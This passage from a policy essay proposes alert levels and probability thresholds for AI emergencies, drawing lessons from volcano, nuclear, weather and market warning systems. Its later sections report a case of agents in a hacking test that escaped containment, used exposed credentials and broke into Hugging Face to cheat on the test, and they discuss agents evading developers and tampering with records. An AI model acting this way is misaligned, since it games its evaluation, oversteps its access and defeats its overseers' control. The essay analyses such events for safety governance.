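A different trigger might weaken the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when prices swing too widely, instead of when they reach a particular level. Traders would then have no fixed price at which to expect a halt, though they might still learn to anticipate one.

### One scale for every American volcano

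The US Geological Survey rates volcanoes as normal, advisory, watch or warning, with a matching colour code for aircraft. This single standard replaced the scales that individual observatories had developed in 2006. The levels describe volcanic activity, and local authorities decide how to respond.

Scientists can measure earthquakes, gas and swelling ground, but the same readings may precede an eruption at one volcano and nothing at another. In September 2015, the USGS raised the alert level for Mauna Loa in Hawaii from normal to advisory after months of frequent earthquakes and swelling. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The art (and science) of assigning volcano alerts levels* (2015) explained that this did not mean an eruption was imminent or certain. Mauna Loa next erupted in November 2022, after its alert level had returned to normal and risen again.

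*Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) draws on interviews and observation at the five USGS observatories from 2007 to 2009. Staff there used the levels alongside phone calls, meetings, maps and written updates, which could explain more than a single word. Fearnley's doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS Volcano Alert Level System*, examined how scientists chose a level. Under the scheme, they were meant to match the level to the volcano's activity, but they also considered local conditions and how people might react. For example, the same tremor matters more beneath a ski resort than on an uninhabited Alaskan island where the main danger is to passing aircraft.

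The scientists had reason to consider the social consequences. A study described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The potential economic impact of volcano alerts* found that keeping a volcano's alert level above normal can reduce house prices even without an eruption. But if scientists keep the level low to protect house prices, it no longer reflects only the danger. Britain avoids this problem for terrorism by setting the threat level separately from the response level.

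Leaving out preset actions can also be dangerous. Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, was at level 2 of 5 when it erupted in December 2019 and killed nearly half of the 47 people there. Level 2 was the highest rating for a volcano that was not erupting. A week earlier, experts had put the chance of an eruption in the next four weeks at 8–14%, according to *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions*. If the risk was the same each day, that was about 0.3–0.5% a day. The level was accurate, but tours continued. A rule suspending tours at level 2 would have saved those lives. Operators could have resumed as soon as the level fell, though they might have lost months of business in years without an eruption.

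St Vincent, in the Caribbean, links its volcano alert levels to required actions. *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano* explains that officials needed 24 to 48 hours' warning to evacuate people before an explosion. After more than three months of slow eruption, scientists saw the activity change, and the government ordered an evacuation on 8 April 2021. The first explosion came the next morning. The warning was shorter than planners wanted, but thousands of people had left and the explosions killed nobody directly.

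### The conditions, and how AI compares

Fixed actions work only when staff can quickly check a measurement that closely tracks the danger. Water levels and stock indexes meet this condition. So do some AI measurements, such as the percentage of requests that a model fails to answer or the number of servers an account rents. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model is deceiving its testers.

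Whoever sets the levels must also understand well how the reading relates to the harm, unless acting by mistake would do little damage. Officials can justify an evacuation when nuclear fuel is uncovered because engineers know what happens next. Stock exchanges know much less about where prices will go in the next hour, so they can justify only a short halt in trading. For most AI hazards, officials' understanding is closer to the exchanges' than to the engineers'. They could automatically pause one suspicious account for 15 minutes, but they would need much better evidence to justify an automatic nationwide suspension.

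The warning must leave enough time for the action. St Vincent needed a day or more to move its people, while an exchange can stop trading almost at once. An AI agent that can copy itself in ten minutes leaves no time for a committee to meet, so the triggers for the fastest AI threats would have to start an automatic or default action.

Fixed levels also work better when the hazard cannot respond to the threshold. A reactor's temperature does not change because of where the threshold is set, but traders may sell early to beat a trading halt. If a cloud company investigates any account with more than 100 servers, a capable AI agent that knows this could rent 99 on each of several accounts.

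Preset actions work only if somebody has the authority and equipment to carry them out and has practised doing so. American nuclear plants agree on their triggers with the governments that would evacuate people. In most countries, AI developers, cloud companies and governments have made no similar agreement.

Finally, officials must update the scheme faster than the hazard changes. A nuclear plant must revise its evacuation time estimate if population growth increases it by 25% or 30 minutes, whichever is less. The Nuclear Energy Institute's 2012 triggers did not apply to small modular reactors because their designs differ too much from those of large plants. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed letting every reactor type use emergency plans and zones suited to its design. Reactor designs change over decades, but developers release new AI models every few months, so an AI office would need to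 review its triggers far more often.

### Which AI hazards come close?

These conditions separate AI hazards that need very different plans:

| Hazard | Available reading | Cheapest useful action | Suitability for fixed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a widely used model | Failed requests, response times | Switch to a backup | Good |
| Programming error that keeps starting new agents | Servers rented, money spent per hour | Pause the account | Good |
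| Help with making a biological weapon | Suspicious conversations among many innocent ones | Suspend the user's account | Partial |
| Theft of model weights | Unusual data transfers | Cut the connection | Partial before the files leave, poor afterwards |
| Agent that evades its developer | Incomplete traces at cloud companies | Pause the known accounts | Poor |
| Model that deceives its testers | No agreed measure | Delay its release | Poor |

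An outage is the easiest case. For its customers, the June withdrawal of Fable 5 was one. A government could agree a scale like this with developers and essential services, and test the numbers in drills:

- Level 1: a model fails more than 5% of requests for ten minutes. The developer tells hospitals and power companies, which check their backups.
- Level 2: it fails most requests for an hour. Those organisations switch to another model or to manual work.
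- Level 3: two major models fail together for an hour. Developers reserve their remaining capacity for essential services.

The level would fall after two hours of normal service. A false alarm at level 1 would lead to a few phone calls. Level 2 could overload a backup if everybody moved to the same one at once. Subrahmanyam found a similar problem in theory, in which traders who expect a halt in the main market move to a smaller one and make its prices less stable. To avoid an overload, hospitals could switch first and other customers could follow in groups.

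A fixed limit also suits a programming error that starts too many agents, because no one is trying to keep the number below the limit. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic cut-offs for this kind of accident. But if the cause turns out to be an agent evading its developer, pausing the account may not end the problem.

Officials could still use the nuclear rule of counting barriers for evasive agents. An agent's barriers might be its training to refuse harmful tasks, the restricted computer environment it runs in, and the developer's ability to switch it off. Losing one could mean level 2, losing two level 3, and losing all three level 4. Officials would then not have to guess the agent's purpose, and could treat a barrier they could not check as potentially lost.

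The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear plant's barriers are physically separate, while an agent that steals an administrator's password might escape its environment and disable its off switch in one step. It might also alter the records meant to reveal the escape. At least one instrument should therefore be independent of the system it monitors, as with the fuel pools after Fukushima. For example, a cloud company could keep billing records where the agent cannot reach them.

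## How sure should a government be before it raises or lowers the level?

Even if an AI agent cannot tamper with an instrument, officials usually have only a probability to act on. A cloud company's billing records might show a sudden jump in rented servers because an agent is copying itself, or because a customer typed an extra zero. Weather forecasters have studied this kind of problem for about a century, because road crews must decide whether to spread salt before anyone knows if the road will freeze. They hold that the evidence needed to justify an action depends on what the action costs and how much harm it would prevent.

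### The cost-loss rule

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the rule by comparing the average expense of acting with that of not acting. Suppose an emergency has probability p and would cause a loss of L. Acting now costs C and would reduce that loss by A.

Expected cost of waiting: p × L

Expected cost of acting: C + p × (L − A)

Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × A, so officials should act when:

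p > C ÷ A

The break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent, which may be much smaller than the whole loss. The earlier calculation for shutting down a cloud network divided by the whole $100 billion, which is correct only if the shutdown would prevent all the damage. If it would prevent half, the break-even probability would double from 2% to 4%.

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. An AI emergency would cost $50 billion, and early action would avert half of that.

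- Suspending one model costs $300 million. It is worth doing above 0.3 ÷ 25 = 1.2%.
- Shutting down a network costs $5 billion. It is worth doing above 5 ÷ 25 = 20%.

Both thresholds compare a measure with doing nothing. If a suspension would avert the same $25 billion as a shutdown, officials should always prefer the suspension. A shutdown makes sense if suspension is impossible, for example because the model runs on servers its developer doesn't control, or if the shutdown would avert more. If it would avert $40 billion, it would save $15 billion more than the suspension but cost $4.7 billion more, so officials should choose it over the suspension only if they are more than about 31% sure the threat is real.

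### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a monitoring system catches 95% of true emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of other cases, and one case in 1,000 is a true emergency. Among 100,000 cases, the system flags 95 of the 100 emergencies and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless cases. The probability that an alarm is real is therefore:

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) = 4.5%

The suspension passes its test, but the shutdown fails its own. An official who knew only that the system catches 95% of emergencies might have ordered both.

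Even if the system caught every emergency, the probability of a real one after an alarm would rise only to 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the system flagged fewer than about 0.4% of harmless cases, a single alarm would justify the shutdown. A second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would also be enough, raising the probability to about 69%. This holds only if the two systems fail for different reasons. If both read the same billing records, one mistyped order could set off both.

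One alarm could therefore be enough for a suspension, while a network shutdown would require confirmation from a company that uses different data. Preparation also reduces the evidence officials need. If hospitals had tested backups, so that a suspension cost $100 million instead of $300 million, the threshold for a suspension would fall from 1.2% to 0.4%.

Organisations outside government have their own thresholds. Richardson cites estimated cost-to-loss ratios ranging from 2–5% for orchard owners to 12.5% for gritting winter roads. Similarly, a hospital that can add a night-shift technician cheaply should act on weaker evidence than a bank that would have to close its payment system. If the AI office published a rough probability with each level, both could compare it with their own thresholds. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather forecasting system, uses the same reasoning to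 assess the value of the system's forecasts to people with different costs.

### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

In the example, the government would suspend about 21 harmless models for every true emergency it caught. The 22 suspensions would cost $6.6 billion but avert $25 billion of damage. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, forecasters may also deliberately predict a rare event too often, such as fog at an airport, because a miss has such serious consequences.

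How sure a government should be depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes a method that requires weather services to state this ratio before anyone scores their forecasts. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, forecasters should warn whenever the probability of the event exceeds 25%. The team tested the method on two years of next-day rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, comparing an automated system with the official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand.

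| | Automated | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of heavy or very heavy rain | 433 | 877 |
| Share of warnings followed by neither | 47% | 61% |
| Share of heavy-rain events with no warning | 56% | 34% |

When misses counted three times as much as false alarms, and errors about very heavy rain counted more than other errors, the two overall scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A service that cared less about false alarms would have preferred the official forecast. An AI office would also have to choose how heavily to weight misses against false alarms. That choice is political because the errors would affect hospitals, developers and the public differently, so ministers should set the ratio and leave specialists to estimate the probability.

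An annual target for false alarms would be a poor substitute. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology aims to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire-weather events while keeping false alarms to no more than 40% of warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that if a forecaster has issued too many false alarms by late in the year, the best way to meet the target could be to warn only when nearly certain. An AI office with a similar target might decide in December not to issue a warning that it would have issued in March.

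### When the probabilities are guesses

Meteorologists have decades of records, but nobody knows whether one suspicious AI case in 100 or one in 10,000 is a true emergency. With the same detector, that difference changes the answer:

| True emergencies | Probability after an alarm | Suspend the model? | Shut down the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | No | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | Yes | No |
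| 1 in 100 | 32% | Yes | Yes |

If officials think the three rates are equally likely, they should average them before applying the detector's result. The average is 0.37%, which gives a probability of about 15% after an alarm. Most of that average comes from the highest rate, so officials who used only the middle rate would act too rarely.

The calculation is still useful when the inputs are poor, because it shows which decisions depend on them. With tested backups, the suspension's 0.4% threshold would be met in all three rows, so officials could order it without settling the argument about rates. The shutdown's threshold is met only in the last row. Before ordering a shutdown, officials should look for evidence that could change the estimate, such as a second company's server logs, provided the danger will not grow much while they wait.

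An irreversible loss strengthens the case for acting early. The rule minimises average cost over many decisions, but a country cannot make up for a permanent disaster in later decisions. Richardson shows that people who especially fear a large loss should act at a lower probability than the simple ratio suggests. The case for acting early is also stronger when the action can be undone, since officials can restore a suspended model but cannot retrieve stolen weights.

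The rule stops being useful when the possible loss is extreme enough. If the emergency would cost $550 trillion, roughly the figure Apollo Research's team used for human extinction, and a $5 billion shutdown would avert half of that loss, the threshold probability is about one in 55,000. No detector or expert panel can distinguish that from one in a million, so almost any alarming theory would justify a shutdown. A shutdown can also do permanent harm, since patients may die when hospitals lose their networks. In such cases, a government could require a specific observation before acting, such as a confirmed unauthorised copy of an AI system, and start with the mildest measure that would keep the disaster avoidable.

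### Do false alarms weaken later responses?

The arithmetic so far depends on people responding as well to the twentieth alarm as to the first. If repeated false alarms made companies so slow that a suspension averted $5 billion instead of $25 billion, the threshold for suspension would rise to 6%, and the 4.5% alarm would no longer justify it.

The best evidence on how false alarms affect people comes from American tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm records and found that a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of false alarms went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. In 2015, Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

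JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found conflicting evidence in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2019. A county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The surveys relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but could not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. False alarms probably do some harm, but how much is uncertain.

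Explaining the odds may help more than avoiding every false alarm. Taggart and colleagues cite a study by LeClerc and Joslyn which found that false alarms reduced trust only moderately, and that well-explained probabilities had a stronger positive effect. Saying "We think there is about a one in 20 chance that this is real" also prepares people for a probable false alarm. Taggart and colleagues expect a higher threshold to be sensible in many situations for warnings issued unusually early, so that forecasters retract fewer of them. An AI office could use a higher threshold for public announcements and still phone hospitals early, since withdrawing a warning made by phone does little harm.

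### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek shelter immediately and ended with "This is not a drill." The Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill recording included the words "this is not a drill", and an officer who said he believed the attack was real sent the alert.

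The software at Hawaii's emergency management agency let one person send a false alert after clicking to confirm. The agency posted on Twitter at 8:20 that there was no threat, but the correction did not reach phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. Staff had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert and had to work out how to send one. Hawaii then required two people to approve each alert and prepared a cancellation message.

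Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied Twitter posts from that morning and found that, after the correction, people complained that they had not known what to do and expressed distrust of the authorities. There has been no real missile attack since, so nobody knows whether the mistake made people slower to respond. The case is therefore stronger evidence about procedures than about the effects of false alarms. A second person's approval takes seconds and would probably have prevented the alert. The same check would suit public warnings about AI, but not brief automatic pauses.

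### What a public warning should contain

In a 1990 review of research on emergency warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen found that people need to know who is sending a message, what the hazard is, where and when it applies, and what to do. People commonly look for confirmation before they act, so if a message omits one of these details, they search for it. The text on phones in Hawaii named the hazard and the place and told people to take shelter, but it didn't name the agency that sent it or say when the missile would arrive.

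For an AI hazard, the "place" a warning names is often a product or a type of account. A useful warning might read: "The national cyber agency has found that the Delta assistant is sending users' passwords to criminals. You are affected if you connected it to your email after Monday. Disconnect it now and change your email password. Next update at 6 p.m." A level could go at the top, but "AI alert level 3" alone would give people none of this information.

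### December 2026: a warning without a level

On 2 December 2026 the US government warned of a danger found by AI, but it did not use an alert scale. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), also referred to a "significant threat".

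The agencies did not name the affected algorithms, and other people offered their own interpretations. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised everyone to assume that the two most widely used families, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by more than 10% the next day (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). Anthropic had added to the confusion two days before the warning by publishing separate research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum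 standards.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the public a clearer message. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it, told people not to worry about their bank accounts, and said that devices with automatic updates would receive the new protection. Organisations were to keep to the existing timetable, which gives them until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Whitehouse did not name the algorithms either, which shows that a warning can withhold technical details and still tell most people what to do.

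On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They, too, saw no immediate threat to the public, but they now planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. A business that followed the news would therefore have seen three different deadlines, "immediately", mid-2027 and 2030.

An alert level could have reconciled some of this. "Level 2: serious, but no attack expected soon" fits both the calm and the urgent statements, and its preset actions could have included a common timetable. It would not have identified the weak algorithms, which the government had reason to withhold because naming them would tell attackers where to look. But instructions can reveal secrets too. The NSA's guidance singled out certain algorithms, and from these Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely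 used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Officials can avoid this by writing the instructions for each level before they learn of any particular weakness.

The cost-loss rule suggests a different pace for each task. Listing where an organisation uses older encryption costs little, so it is worthwhile even if the danger is remote. Replacing all of it in a few weeks could break important systems, the outcome Soghoian fears from panic. NIST (2026) advised organisations to speed up but to start with high-risk and critical systems. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, and better encryption will not protect data they have already copied. Organisations that hold long-lived secrets therefore have the most reason to hurry.

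### When to lower the level

The December warnings came with no condition for ending them. An alert scheme needs such a condition for each level, or a level may stay in force too long, as happened with the American colour-coded terrorism alert, which stayed at yellow for more than seven years.

An expiry date is the simplest rule for lowering the level. It suits a warning based on reports that investigators cannot trace to a definite cause, such as intelligence that somebody plans to steal a model. The 15-day limit once proposed for American terrorism alerts would work here, with renewal only on new evidence. However, an expiry date alone is a poor reason to restore a suspended model, since the fault may still be there. The government could let the national level expire but keep the model suspended until somebody has checked the repair.

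Officials also need to keep the level from rising and falling every few days as their estimate changes, which they can do by setting a lower threshold for keeping it raised than for raising it. The cost-loss rule supports this when much of an action's cost comes at the start. Suppose $200 million of the suspension's $300 million cost goes on moving customers to backups, and each further month costs $100 million. Once the customers have moved, another month of suspension is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.4% ($100 million ÷ $25 billion), although starting the suspension required 1.2%.

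Officials can use the two thresholds to decide how long to keep searching for copies of an agent. Suppose a developer has suspended the model that the copies rely on, so any copy left on a rented server would start working again when the developer restored the model. Officials think there is an even chance that one remains, and they think it would cause the $50 billion emergency. Each weekly search has an 80% chance of finding it.

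| Weeks with nothing found | Probability that a copy remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% |

With a single threshold of 1.2%, officials would restore the model after three weeks. The lower threshold for keeping the alert level raised adds a fourth week. The calculation assumes that each search has an independent chance of finding the copy. If the copy is hidden somewhere the searchers never look, ten more weeks of the same search will provide no new evidence, so they should change their methods or bring in another company's records.

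If investigators know the cause, they can ask for proof that it is gone, such as an outside test of a repaired safeguard. The testers should also try the original attack on the unrepaired version. If the attack fails there too, the test can't show whether the repair worked. They should then try variations of the attack, because a repair may block the exact wording but miss a slightly different one.

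The measures attached to a level don't all have to end at the same time. In the worked example, officials should reopen the network once the probability no longer justifies keeping it closed, even if the model stays suspended for another month. Cloud companies could keep watching for new copies for months after the suspension ends, because doing so takes little effort.

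## Do fixed levels fail when the event is new?

An alert scheme's triggers are based on past events and ones its writers can imagine, so a new kind of event may match none of them. Officials then have a harder job than a cloud company searching for copies of an AI agent, because the company knows what a copy looks like. The IST scale's designers admit that their own indicators have this problem, and both New Zealand and England had to rewrite their Covid-19 levels within months of introducing them.

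A single number is also a problem because an event can do little damage and still reveal that a developer cannot confine its own models, and one level cannot show both. Raising the level takes time too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think people will most likely lose control of AI gradually, but a fast agent could move a country from level 1 to level 5 conditions before officials had met to discuss level 2.

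A list of criteria can also give a nervous official a respectable reason to wait. Someone who might otherwise have phoned the minister can decide not to because only one of the two required cloud companies has confirmed the report. If this happened often, the scheme would be worse than none, because it would discourage officials from improvising during events its designers had not foreseen. Timothy Edgar of Brown University made a related complaint about the US cyber severity schema, as Risk and Resilience Hub reported. Edgar thought that every cyber incident was unique, and that officials should spend little or no time deciding whether an incident was a level three or a level five.

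### Ten incidents at a desk

Researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tested whether written criteria catch real AI incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials would apply them in order:

1. AI causation: did AI help to cause the incident?
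2. Scope: does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Harm: what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
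6. Spread: does containing the incident require several countries to coordinate?
7. Irreversibility: will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

An incident escalates if it meets criterion 3, or if it causes harm of at least Level 4 and spreads across borders. Near misses and less severe cross-border incidents lead to an "alert", which means sharing information or offering help. Officials discard the rest.

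The team applied these steps to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which criterion, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexualised images of real people made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; a network of websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
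| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; reported Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The image and psychological harm incidents revealed a fault in the severity scale. Grok produced about 6,700 of the images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI had disclosed that around 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. Yet neither incident reached Level 4 in any category of harm. The scale's descriptions did not adequately cover distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both incidents scored Level 3 in several categories, but the assessors had no rule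 for combining those scores.

Both incidents escalated anyway, because criterion 4 let the team treat many small cases as a single large one. The paper does not fully explain how a group of cases that scores Level 3 in every category can pass a test set at Level 4. The assessors seem to have relied partly on their own sense that the harm was severe, and an official who followed the written scale strictly might not have escalated either incident.

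Triggers that require confirmed harm have a different fault. A developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but not what the thieves are doing with them. If it must report only after somebody is hurt, the report will come after the best chance to intervene. Gomez and colleagues found that most of the serious-incident definitions in the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, wait for harm in this way. They would escalate before harm under three conditions: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. WHO's rules similarly require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

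Some harms also have no beginning or end. If half a million people a week show signs of distress, a trigger based on the presence of harm would keep the alert level raised permanently, and people would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An unusual change in the rate of harm would then trigger the alert, so developers would need to agree on what to count and keep counting it.

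A desk exercise like this can find contradictions and missing definitions with little effort, but it cannot show that tired officials with incomplete information would reach the same answers, especially when the people applying the criteria also wrote them. The ten incidents also provide little evidence about false alarms. All three discarded cases seem to have been excluded because they were out of scope or AI's role was doubtful, so none tested whether the framework would avoid triggering an alert for a minor incident that AI clearly caused. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently and recommend exercises with several organisations.

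### The break-in at Hugging Face

A harder case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents went looking for the answers so they could pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that most of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

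The company had several chances to notice:

- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: agents have knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident, closes the weaknesses it has found, and resumes testing on 7 July.
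- 8 July: agents reach the internet again.
- 11–13 July: agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 July: another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. They took more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used exposed passwords or keys to enter accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering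 with its public models, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. The damage was small for an intrusion of this size, but OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### Four ratings for one event

The IST scale applies to the world as a whole, but a single case can meet its criteria. The agents used credentials and data without permission, which is unauthorised resource acquisition. They worked together to get past security controls, which IST's full definition of manipulation includes. They also sought a passing mark in ways the testers never intended, which is a form of goal misgeneralisation. Three indicators in a single case point to Level 4, as does the criterion about systems that operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms.

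The event could also be rated Level 3 under Verma's question of whether people can still reverse it, because Hugging Face removed the agents and OpenAI stopped the test. Someone could argue for Level 5 because the agents pursued the wrong goal on their own and the effects spread between several companies' systems.

Under Gruetzemacher's narrow definition, the event barely counts as a loss of control, because people regained control without extreme cost. It most resembles the framework's "nuisance rogue" case, in which a system resists control but lacks the ability or access to be seriously hard to contain. That makes it Class 0, which calls for closer monitoring and isolation of the affected systems, roughly what the companies did.

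Under the Arcadia criteria, AI clearly caused the incident and no exclusion applies. OpenAI's agents had operated outside the company's limits for weeks, which looks like a loss of developer control and would mean immediate escalation to other governments. But Gomez and colleagues rated the case of the coding agent that attacked the maintainer as only an alert, although nobody had identified who was running the agent. If that case fell short of criterion 3, somebody could argue that this incident did too and treat it as a near miss.

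The US cyber schema ranks incidents mainly by their likely damage. Level 2 suits 16 July, when the attacker was unidentified and might still have affected the economy or national security. Level 1 fits better five days later, when the source was known and had been stopped. Both are below Level 3, where an incident counts as "significant". Below that level, federal agencies typically do little more than work together to understand the possible effects, according to Cyber Defense Magazine. Another team might choose different levels, since *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) found that the presidential directive behind the schema gave no standard method for ranking incidents.

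| Scheme | Most natural rating | Other defensible ratings | Action prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST warning scale | Level 4 of 5 | Level 3 or 5 | None |
| Gruetzemacher's classes | Class 0, the lowest | Outside the framework | Monitoring and isolation |
| Arcadia criteria | Escalate | Alert | International coordination |
| US cyber schema | Level 2, then Level 1 | Level 1 throughout | Joint work to understand the event |

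So the same break-in is one step from the top of one scale and at the bottom of another. This is partly reasonable, because the IST scale measures what the behaviour reveals, Gruetzemacher's measures how drastic a response is justified, and the cyber schema measures damage. But the spread within the IST scale is a fault in its wording, as it was with the deleted database.

The ratings would have been far lower in late May, when they could have done the most good. OpenAI had then seen misbehaviour only in its own tests, which is Level 1 on the IST scale. There would have been nothing to rate under the cyber schema, and no government could have applied any scheme without a report from OpenAI.

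OpenAI's own response on 5 July is the best evidence for the objection. Staff classed what they saw as a security incident and did what that category called for, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the service. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why agents' messages to each other mattered. A day after testing resumed, the agents were back on the internet. Gruetzemacher warns about this mistake, since people who lift containment before dealing with the threat return to where they started. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

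### Events that always escalate

A rule does not have to predict an event to catch it, as the reporting triggers at Fukushima showed. A government could keep a short list of such triggers for AI, and require a developer to call the AI office whenever:

- an agent gets onto the internet or into an outside system without permission;
- a model's weights leave the developer's control;
- the developer tries to stop a model and fails;
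- a model gives substantial help with a weapon that could kill large numbers of people.

The first item would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. Nobody would have needed to foresee that agents would leave each other messages or attack a company to cheat on a test.

Such a rule could apply too often. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Lesser escapes may be much more common. A narrower rule, covering only agents that break into another organisation's private systems, would produce fewer calls. But OpenAI did not learn that its agents had done this until 20 July, so the narrower rule would not have prompted a call in time. The broad rule is better if the required action takes little effort, such as a phone call and a review by someone senior who is not running the test.

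Even a good list is limited to the events its writers imagined. This one omits slow psychological harm to chatbot users, which would need the tolerance-based trigger that Gomez and colleagues propose.

### Several ratings instead of one

Officials could rate each part of an event separately. On the two days of public disclosure, the Hugging Face case might have looked like this:

| | 16 July | 21 July |
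|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Low | Low |
| Ability of the AI system | High | High |
| Can people stop it? | At Hugging Face, yes; elsewhere, unknown | Yes |
| Do investigators understand it? | Poorly | Partly |

This is more useful than "level 2" or "level 4" because each row suggests a different response. On 16 July understanding was poor, so the next step was to question developers. By 21 July ability was high but harm was low, so testing needed to be safer, but there was no need to warn hospitals.

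However, hospitals and power companies cannot be expected to interpret four ratings, so someone still has to turn them into one instruction. The nuclear rule, under which the most serious condition sets the class, would work for a case that is grave in one respect, but it would leave the Grok images at Level 3 because they were bad in several respects and extreme in none. A scheme could add a rule that Level 3 in three categories counts as Level 4. The threshold of three categories is only a suggestion, and officials would need to test it on past incidents to see how many minor ones it would raise to Level 4.

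### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Default actions answer the objection about speed, and OpenAI has adopted something similar since the break-in. According to CyberScoop, staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved.

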